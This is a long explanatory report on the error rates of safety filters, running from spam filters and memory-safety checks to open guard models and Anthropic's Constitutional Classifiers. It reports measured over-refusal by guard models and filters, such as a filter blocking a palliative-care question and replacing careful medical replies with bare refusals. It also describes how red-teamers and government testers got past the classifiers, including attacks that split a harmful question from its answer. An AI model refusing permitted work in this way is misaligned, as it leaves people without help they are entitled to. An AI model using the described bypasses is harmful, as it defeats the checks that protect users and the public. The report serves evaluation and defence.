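Google says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This is Google's own measurement, and the page gives no false-positive rate. Van Allen (2015) reports older figures from Google in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*. Less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder, and spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox. The article's title describes the inbox figure as blocking 99.9% of spam, but the two are equivalent only if people are sent about as much wanted mail as spam.

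Google (2023) reported that a new text-processing component had raised spam detection by 38% and cut the false-positive rate by 19.4%. The filter already caught 99.9% of spam, so the 38% gain presumably describes one part of the system. Even so, the better classifier reduced both missed spam and false positives.

Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security products, reports both error rates for Microsoft 365's basic filter in *VB ESA* (2026). In May 2026, the filter blocked 25,502 of 25,610 spam messages (99.58%) and five of 376 wanted messages (1.3%). With so few wanted messages, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. Virus Bulletin used the filter only as a baseline for testing other products and warns against drawing general conclusions about Microsoft 365 from the results.

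In the larger test that Răileanu and Luca ran for the same company that month, nine of 11 products caught over 99% of about 98,000 spam messages and blocked none of 1,177 ordinary wanted ones. The weakest product, a free open-source filter, caught 68% of the spam and blocked 3.3% of the wanted mail. The ranking score subtracts five points for each percentage point of false positives and one for each percentage point of missed spam.

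A filter's average performance can also hide days when it works badly. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* (2026) describes a weekend in January when Gmail let large amounts of promotional mail into inboxes and put false security warnings on legitimate messages.

### Exact checks on running programs

Some security checks avoid most false alarms by testing for something engineers can define exactly. Many software attacks exploit a bug that lets a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess can overwrite the return address, which determines where the program goes when it finishes its current function. An attacker who controls that address can take over the program.

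A stack canary is a secret, usually random value that a program places in front of a function's return address. Before the function returns, the program checks the value and shuts down if it has changed. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

Control-flow integrity covers more of a program's behaviour. An analysis of the code first lists the legitimate destinations of each jump or function call whose target can vary. While the program runs, a check stops these jumps and calls from going anywhere else.

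Nothing in a correctly written program overwrites the canary, so the check almost never raises a false alarm. A bug can set it off without an attack, but the program's memory is corrupt in either case, and stopping is usually sensible. Without false alarms, Axelsson's base-rate problem disappears. Control-flow integrity comes close to having no false alarms, but it can stop a working program if the analysis misses a legitimate destination. Engineers can avoid that by allowing more destinations, but attackers can then use those destinations too.

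Attackers got around both checks with methods that the defined property didn't cover. A canary can't detect a change to memory that leaves the canary intact, and it fails if another bug reveals its value. Attackers defeated control-flow integrity by using only permitted jumps, or by altering data such as a record of whether a user is an administrator. The checks still made many attacks much harder. Engineers can also state in advance what such a check will stop, whereas Lowd and Meek had to attack their spam filters to find out how easily the filters failed.

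### How far the comparison with language models holds

Nobody can define a harmful request as exactly as an overwritten canary, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking, as with the virologist's question about a pathogen. A language model's filter therefore has to rely on examples, as a spam filter does, and its operator has to choose a threshold and expect people to reword whatever the filter blocks.

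Exact checks are still useful for agents. For example, an operator can prevent an agent from changing files outside one folder without using a classifier. The agent could still delete the wrong file inside the folder, much as an attacker can do damage through permitted jumps.

The comparison with spam is weakest where one success can do great harm. Dalvi and colleagues treated blocking a wanted message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as missing spam, because one more unwanted advertisement hardly matters. For a request that could help someone make a biological weapon, a miss could be far worse than a false alarm, so a company might choose a safety margin. A filter that stops 99.9% of spam removes nearly all of the sender's income, but someone seeking dangerous instructions may need only one answer. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have a 63%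 chance of at least one success. The comparison works better for misuse that depends on volume, such as using a chatbot to write thousands of scam messages.

Spam filters and chatbot filters also differ in which mistakes their operators hear about. Someone who receives spam sees the miss and can report it, but may not notice a wanted message in the spam folder. A chatbot user notices a false refusal immediately, but one who gets dangerous help has no reason to tell the company, and the eventual victim may never know that a chatbot was involved. A chatbot filter's misses can therefore continue for a long time without producing the labels needed for retraining, and the company can't take back an answer that somebody has already read.

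Prompt injection is closer to spam because an outsider sends the harmful text and the user is the target. But users may never see the hidden instructions, so they are less likely to report them than to report an unwanted email.

A chatbot company has one advantage over an email provider, because its users usually need an account and it can see their failed attempts as well as their successful ones. A search that took thousands of test messages, like those in Lowd and Meek's experiments, would be conspicuous from a single account, and the company could suspend that account. But attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, and some may not need to test the filter at all. Lowd and Meek's simulated sender could get half of the blocked spam through with no test messages by adding more words.

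## Guard models on public tests and benign traffic

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. Anyone can download the best-known ones and use them to check another model's inputs and outputs. Outside researchers can therefore test them far more easily than the private filters of large AI companies.

### How guard models are trained and attached

Developers usually build a guard model by taking an existing language model and training it further to predict whether prompts and answers are labelled safe or unsafe. Many guard models also output the kind of harm.

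Developers trained the early guard models on small datasets. According to *TRACE*, Meta trained the first Llama Guard in 2023 on about 14,000 examples. Google trained ShieldGemma in 2024 on 10,500 examples covering sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Alibaba used 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard in 2025 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy the operator supplies, so the rules can change without retraining the model.

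Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained one guard to imitate another's reasoning without writing it out. The first guard writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and compares them. The second was 19 times faster than the first when handling one prompt at a time.

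Their results also show how much a guard depends on its training labels. A version trained on the Aegis 2.0 dataset reached an F1 of 88.0% on that dataset's test prompts, but only 70.4% on test prompts from another dataset, ToxicChat. A version trained on ToxicChat reached 83.7% on the same ToxicChat prompts. The datasets contain different kinds of prompts, and their creators probably also drew the line between safe and unsafe differently.

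The guard is usually a separate model that checks prompts, answers or both. If users see an answer while the main model is still writing it, the guard has to check it repeatedly, which can be expensive. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a second large model made the system cost up to 2.7 times as much to run as the main model alone.

Their own filter, developed at Alibaba, is a small classifier that reads the numbers the main model computes internally as it processes text. It scores 29 kinds of risk, each with its own threshold. It reduced the main model's output speed by less than 3%. Of the unsafe answers it caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text, early enough to stop most of the answer. However, engineers have to train a new version for every main model.

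### Eighteen guards on one test

*TRACE* compared 18 guard models in August 2026 on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The researchers took dangerous prompts from S-Eval, a test set covering nine kinds of harm and ten styles of attack, and harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four open models wrote out their reasoning and an answer to each prompt. The researchers included two models edited to stop them refusing, so the test contained many harmful answers. Three other language models labelled everything by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases where no model in the majority could quote supporting evidence.

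These are the F1 scores of seven of the guards:

| Guard model | Year | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | 2023 | 39.9% | 24.3% | 34.7% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 2024 | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 2025 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 2025 | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 2025 | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 2025 | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
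| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 2026 | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |

The figures in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters. More than half of the prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score roughly 70%. The first three guards in the table scored lower than that.

Even the best guards made many mistakes of both kinds:

| Guard model | Text checked | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
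|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (8B) | Prompts | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | Reasoning | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | Answers | 14.8% | 10.6% |

A model's reasoning was the hardest text for most of the guards to judge. One likely cause is that developers trained most of them on prompts and finished answers. This weakness matters if users can see the reasoning, because a model may work through harmful details before it refuses.

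Among the other guards, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 flagged a much larger share of safe text than they missed of unsafe text, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard (from the research institute Ai2) and gpt-oss-safeguard did the opposite. *TRACE* tested each guard at only one setting, so some of these differences might shrink if an operator adjusted the thresholds.

The scores also depend on how S-Eval defines harm. Its categories include unqualified financial, medical and legal advice, which ShieldGemma's four categories don't cover. YuFeng-XGuard has an advantage because its categories closely match S-Eval's. A broad definition can also cause false alarms. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

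### Over-refusal tests and everyday requests

Researchers have built test sets to measure over-refusal. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt asks how best to choke an opponent in judo. OR-Bench, short for over-refusal benchmark, also tests whether models reject harmless requests that look risky.

These tests can reveal a filter that reacts to the word "choke" without understanding the question. But they are a poor guide to how often a filter will bother ordinary users, who rarely ask such questions. Suppose a filter blocks 10% of harmless requests that sound dangerous and 0.24% of all other harmless requests. If 1% of harmless requests sound dangerous, its overall false-positive rate is:

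0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.24% ≈ 0.34%

That is about a thirtieth of its rate on the dangerous-sounding requests.

The 10% and 0.24% are close to what one version of PGuard scored on XSTest and on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that researchers generated with a language model. Lin and colleagues also tested several guards on WildChat conversations that they treated as harmless. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each guard flagged:

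| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| PGuard (one version) | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.4% |

The two over-refusal tests rank the guards very differently. WildGuard had the fewest false alarms of the five on XSTest but nearly the most on OR-Bench, and YuFeng-XGuard had far fewer on OR-Bench than on XSTest. Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rates are high partly because the researchers counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe.

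The six text versions of PGuard intercepted at most 0.6% of harmless queries from Alpaca but at least 7.0% of those from WildChat. Averaged over the two datasets, their rates ranged from 3.7% to 5.1%. A service whose users mostly ask for recipes and summaries would probably see a rate closer to Alpaca's.

Four of the five guards in the table flagged WildChat more often than XSTest, although nobody wrote WildChat's prompts to look dangerous. Some of those flags may have been correct, because WildChat includes unsafe conversations and *PGuard* does not explain how it identified the harmless ones. However, PolyGuard also flagged 9.1% of the prompts that *TRACE* labelled safe, most of which probably came from WildChat, so bad labels are unlikely to explain all the flags. Real users write fiction, discuss sex and swear, and guards may flag these conversations even when they break no rule.

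A threshold that works on one kind of harmless text can fail on another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) adjusted several filters so that each would block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. One of these filters then blocked 15% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench and 26% of another set of harmless prompts, written as counterparts to harmful requests. Operators should therefore set thresholds using their own traffic.

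### Checking answers when the prompt is unclear

An answer often shows whether an ambiguous question was harmless. In the PGuard tests, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 12.9% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 1.8% of the answers. An operator could therefore block the most suspicious prompts immediately and check the answers to uncertain ones.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this idea with Jev, the classifier that Beno used to check agents' actions. They placed it around a small open model and tested it on 720 harmful prompts, 520 from AdvBench (an older test set) and 200 from XSTest, along with XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The table compares different thresholds, with and without a review of answers.

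| Setup | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Block scores of 0.5 or more | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) | 0 |
| Block scores of 0.9 or more | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) | 0 |
| Block scores of 0.9 or more, and review answers to prompts scoring from 0.3 to 0.9 | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) | 79 |

The refusal rate for safe prompts was 10.8% with the simple filter set at 0.5 and 4.0% with selective review. The third row shows that the higher threshold caused this drop. Adding the review stopped seven more answers to harmful prompts and six more to safe ones. One of the researchers read these 13 answers and judged six of them harmless.

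The review allowed some questions that the simple filter had blocked, such as "What is suicide?", but it also blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a television show, which the simple filter had let through. During the review, Jev received only the answer, without the question that would have shown the massacre was fictional.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also compared selective review with a single filter whose threshold they had chosen more carefully. Review was slightly better on the prompts used for tuning, but not consistently better on prompts held back for testing, so the study is weak evidence for the extra step. The study is also small, and a filter that reads the question and answer together might do better.

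"Answered" in the table means only that the model didn't refuse. Of 40 sampled answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful prompts, six were safe. The results also depend heavily on which harmful prompts are used. With selective review, the system answered 0.6% of the AdvBench prompts but 18.5% of XSTest's unsafe ones, which were harder for Jev to recognise. A company that tested only on AdvBench could conclude that almost any threshold was safe.

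### Adding up the false alarms of several filters

Companies often use several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If any filter can block a request, their false alarms accumulate, as those of Beno's 23 rules did. For two filters with false-positive rates a and b that make mistakes independently, the combined rate is:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two independent filters have false positive rates of 2% and 3%, a harmless request has a 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.06% chance of passing both, so together they block 4.94% of harmless requests. Ten independent filters with a false positive rate of 1% each would block 9.6%.

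Real filters may not be independent. In the first example, the combined false alarm rate would be 3% if the filters' false alarms overlapped as much as possible, and 5% if they never overlapped. More overlap therefore means fewer benign requests are flagged, but similar filters may also miss the same attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the overlap with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. The safeguards were a guard model, four other filters, an instruction that made the model more cautious, and a method that altered several copies of each request and compared the answers. The researchers counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt went unanswered, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

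| | 100 counterparts to harmful prompts | 400 prompts from OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| At least one safeguard refused when tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven safeguards running together | 83% | 99.5% |

In the first set, 60% of the prompts were refused in at least one of the separate tests, well below the 81% predicted for independent safeguards. But that prediction counts Vicuna's own refusals seven times, because they are part of every safeguard's result. Counting them once lowers the prediction to about 68%, assuming that every safeguard left those refusals in place. The filters' own mistakes therefore overlapped less than the gap between 60% and 81% suggests.

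When all seven safeguards ran together, the system refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the model's input, so they can cause new refusals in combination. Filters that only block can't interact in this way, so their combined false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that at least one of them flags.

These refusal rates are extreme because the prompts resembled dangerous ones and the model was old. Five of the seven extra safeguards barely reduced the success of attacks designed to get past them. Before adding a filter, an operator should check how many harmful requests it catches that the existing filters miss, and how many new false alarms it causes.

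An operator can also reduce false alarms by blocking only what two filters both flag, but a harmful request then gets through if either filter misses it. In the PGuard study, requiring both filters to agree lowered the share of Alpaca answers blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%.

### When a correct flag leads to a worse reply

A filter can make a reply less useful even when it correctly flags the request. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* with 1,100 high-risk medical prompts about subjects such as poisoning, overdose and suicide. A good reply to such a prompt withholds dangerous details but still offers safe guidance, such as a general safety principle and advice to consult a doctor.

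The researchers used a language model to score each reply. One score, safe helpfulness, measured whether the reply gave useful guidance without harmful details. These are the results for two models with and without Llama Guard 3 (the 1B version) checking prompts:

| System | Unsafe replies | Safe helpfulness (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the filter | 0.1% | 1.3 |
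| Mistral 7B | 38.9% | 65.3 |
| Mistral 7B with the filter | 0.1% | 1.3 |

Llama 3.1 already handled nearly all the prompts safely, so the filter prevented only about 16 unsafe replies out of 1,100. It also replaced hundreds of careful replies with a standard refusal that gave no medical guidance. Someone asking about an overdose would lose advice that might have helped. The filter was much more valuable for Mistral, where it prevented over 400 unsafe replies.

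A second score, which measured how well refusals prevented harmful assistance, rose from 98.1 to 99.8 for Llama 3.1. A company that looked only at this score and the unsafe replies would conclude that the filter had improved the system. The wording of the standard refusal caused much of the loss in helpfulness, so an operator could recover some of it by adding safe advice or emergency contacts to the refusal.

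Li and colleagues also measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless questions from medical exams. Llama Guard 3 detected 98.6% of the high-risk prompts and blocked 7.4% of the exam questions, while OpenAI's moderation service detected only 46.0% and blocked 0.2%. The paper's appendix gives different false-positive rates for Llama Guard (6.4%) and ShieldGemma (1.3%, compared with 5.3% in the main text), so the ranking of the filters is less certain than the difference in their detection rates. One of the exam questions Llama Guard blocked was about relieving breathing problems in palliative care.

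## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Most guard models screen for many kinds of harm, and the ones tested on WildChat flagged at least 5% of its apparently harmless prompts. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are much narrower and screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people ask a chatbot about anything close to these subjects, so a very low false-positive rate is possible. Outsiders can't download the classifiers, and most of the evidence about them comes from Anthropic.

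### From written rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of content to block and content to allow. For example, the chemical weapons list in *Constitutional Classifiers* forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. The classifier is meant to ignore crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as forging an identity document, which the main model's safety training has to handle.

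Anthropic's researchers use the list to produce training examples. A language model without safety training writes questions on each topic, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers filter out accidental refusals. To add variety, they translate the examples, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. After adding harmless text from contractors, they train one classifier to score what the user writes and another to score the model's answer.

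The output classifier can't wait for the complete answer, because users see the text as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A user might already have read something dangerous by then, which happened in 1.17% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts in a test.

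The list of allowed content helps the filter catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Adding training examples from that list improved detection by over 40%. Because the researchers cap the false alarm rate, a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold and misses more attacks.

Written rules also make the filter quicker to update, because Anthropic can add a rule and immediately generate examples for it. A spam filter's owner has to wait for users to label new spam.

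### Three filters behind the 2025 results

The 2025 paper reports on several versions of the filter, and its best-known results come from different ones:

| Version | Forbidden topics | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Attacks used to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of traffic | Live attempts by 183 active testers |
| Improved version | The same | About 1.7% | A sample of the testers' earlier prompts |
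| Chemical version | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | Automated jailbreak attempts |

Red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, tested the prototype. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated from usage logs and a survey that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic describes the effort as over 3,000 hours.

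None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reached that level on more than six questions. Many of the highest-scoring answers were long and full of loosely related technical detail, and the researchers thought they were less useful than their scores suggested.

The prototype refused 44% of requests, too many for a commercial chatbot, so its resistance to attack is weak evidence of what a usable filter can do. The researchers made the filter more practical by expanding the list of allowed content, training on more examples and adjusting the thresholds. They also switched to a smaller model for the classifiers.

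The chemical version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic says the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. This does not rule out false alarms, because the sample of 5,000 conversations was too small to measure such a small increase reliably.

False alarms were much more common in chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused, about nine times the overall increase in refusals. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same detection rate, which suggests that some of the errors came from limited ability in chemistry.

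### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a chemical weapons filter for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. The 339 people who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours trying to pass the rest, in over 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

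The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test dangerous instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the filter and retrain the classifiers on new attacks. But a real attacker could have more than a week to work and a stronger motive than a $20,000 prize.

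### Whether a partial jailbreak matters

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need reliable help with most of them. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this choice, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

The 2025 paper includes a simple model that helps to show when each side is right. It assumes that someone with an unguarded chatbot has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the prototype filter, the person has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting a partial one, which lowers the chance of completing the step to 50%. The overall chance per step is then:

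0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

Completing a process means succeeding at every step:

| Number of steps | Chance of completing them all, unguarded | Chance of completing them all, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 5 | 77% | 27% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% |

The filter makes success tens of thousands of times less likely when a process has 50 steps, but prevents only about two-thirds of successes when it has five. Willison's objection is strongest when an attacker needs only a few missing pieces, as a trained chemist might. The model doesn't allow for retrying a failed step, so it probably exaggerates the protection for long processes. The researchers present it as an illustration, not an estimate, although they consider the 60% figure generous to the attacker because it reflects their most successful tester.

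### Judging the question and answer together

The January 2026 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began with further attacks on the older design. Some succeeded because one classifier saw only the question and the other saw only the answer, and each could look harmless on its own.

These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggested that somebody could find one that reduced the model's capability less.

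Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the question first, then rereads the question and answer together as the answer is generated. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The new design needed 50% more computing power because a larger model had to read every answer.

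### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller one reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to the exchange classifier. If it passes on a harmless exchange, the user usually notices nothing, because the larger classifier can clear it.

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one. If running the large one on every exchange costs 1 unit, the two-stage system costs:

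1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total because it reads all the traffic. The full two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Updating the large classifier and improving the software reduced compute by a factor of three, and adding the first stage reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

### Reading the model's internal activations

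The next change almost eliminated the cost of the first stage. Like PGuard, the new first stage reads the main model's internal numbers, which are called activations. It is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one of Google's open models, the researchers estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

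The probe is harder to train than to run because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared paragraph. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe could then learn to treat the opening as harmless, and training still heavily penalized confident false alarms on harmless answers. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would be less likely to cause a refusal.

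The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so using it alone would have been worse for scientists.

### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The decision on those exchanges depends on both scores:

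final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores can be negative, and a higher score means more suspicion. Suppose the threshold is 0, the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 2, and the classifier gives it −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the user gets an answer. If either filter could refuse the question alone, the probe's mistake would have blocked it, and the two filters' false alarms would accumulate as they do in other stacked systems.

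Combining scores helps most when the filters make different mistakes. On the red-teaming data, the Haiku classifier's scores were less similar to the probe's than to those of another separate classifier. Combining the probe and the Haiku classifier caught more attacks than either did alone at the same refusal rate. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the results, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

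### How 5.5% becomes 0.05%

During the month of shadow deployment, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, these are the approximate numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Queries |
|---|---|
| Checked by the probe | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated to the second stage | 55,000 |
| Cleared by the second stage | 54,500 |
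| Refused | 500 |

The second stage would refuse only about one in 110 of the queries it received. If the probe refused every query it currently escalates, the system would refuse one user query in 18 instead of one in 2,000.

The probe's threshold has to be low because the second stage never sees what the probe misses. The share of attacks that the system catches is:

share escalated by the probe × share of those that the second stage catches

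If the probe escalated 99% of attacks and the second stage caught 95% of those, the system would catch about 94%. If the probe escalated only 80%, the system would catch at most 80%, however good the second stage was.

Escalation also keeps compute use low. The probe needs almost no compute, so the system uses about 5.5% as much as running the large classifier on everything. The earlier two-stage system used about 43%, roughly eight times as much as the new one. Anthropic says the filter adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

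A security team could not easily use a first stage like this one. In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day with 100 harmful ones, the probe would escalate about 550,000 requests, and at least 99.98% of these would be harmless. Axelsson's security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms. Earlier false alarms don't affect how a second classifier judges the next request, so the probe's low precision only increases the computing power needed.

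### The four systems compared

The 2026 paper compares the older design with each of the three new ones. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Added compute (previous generation = 100) | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities (red-team queries) | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
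|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 (695,000) | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 (226,000) | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 (569,000) | 0.0088 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 (198,000) | 0.0051 |

The reduction in cost is large and clear. The final system did not have the lowest refusal rate, however. It refused about 40% more queries than the two-stage cascade, although the researchers measured the systems at different times and on different models, so such a small gap may not mean much. (An alternative abstract for the paper presents the cascade as the main system, which is why some descriptions give a refusal rate of 0.036%.)

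The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it appears from the rates, because testers found only 14 vulnerabilities in the first and final systems combined, over 893,000 queries. If both systems were equally hard to break and the discoveries were random, testers would find one vulnerability or none in the final system about 15% of the time.

For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the top red-teaming reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the testers, so a simple comparison with the earlier systems may understate the strength of the newer ones.

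### Two refusal rates for the older design

The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, but the 2025 paper reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 paper doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the two figures describe different versions of the same design, with different thresholds and ways of counting.

The 0.073% figure comes from a new version that the researchers set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The 2025 limits were looser, allowing up to 5% false positives on single-question WildChat conversations and an increase of up to 0.5 points on longer ones. The newer figure also counts queries rather than conversations, which tends to give a lower rate for the same filter. The two versions also covered different topics and guarded different models.

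Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Measured against the 0.073% in the paper's own comparison, the drop is about 32%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the thresholds and the method of counting rather than the new design.

### What the red-teaming can and can't establish

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. That is less than half the estimated time spent on either the 2025 prototype or the public demonstration. The only universal jailbreak in the demonstration appeared near the end of the week.

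Such a result needs caution because it depends on who takes part in the red-teaming and what tools they have. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme for the two-stage cascade found no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

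Anthropic designed the filters, chose the questions, wrote the grading system and paid the testers. It had good reason to look for weaknesses because it was going to rely on the filters, and it published several unfavourable results. But nobody outside the company can repeat the tests on production traffic, and the tests don't measure how many real attacks the filters miss.

The software around a classifier can also fail. During the 2025 red-teaming, a bug let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Because of this bug, one report initially looked like a universal jailbreak.

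### Tests by outside experts

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested several versions of the classifiers before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

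The government testers had advantages that most attackers lack. Anthropic gave them internal documents, models without safeguards, and the classifiers' scores, which showed whether each change to an attack brought it closer to success. Their findings therefore show that weaknesses existed, but not how quickly an ordinary user would find them.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also describes progress between two systems released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers about biological misuse. For the later one, an expert needed over seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The report doesn't name the two systems, but it attributes the general improvement to several companies'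 extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers.

This progress did not extend to all harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes a model that UK AISI took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies, who works at the institute, calls attack time a rough measure, but it is useful here because the same team attacked the same model in both cases. The difference fits a narrow filter, which provides little protection on subjects outside its list.

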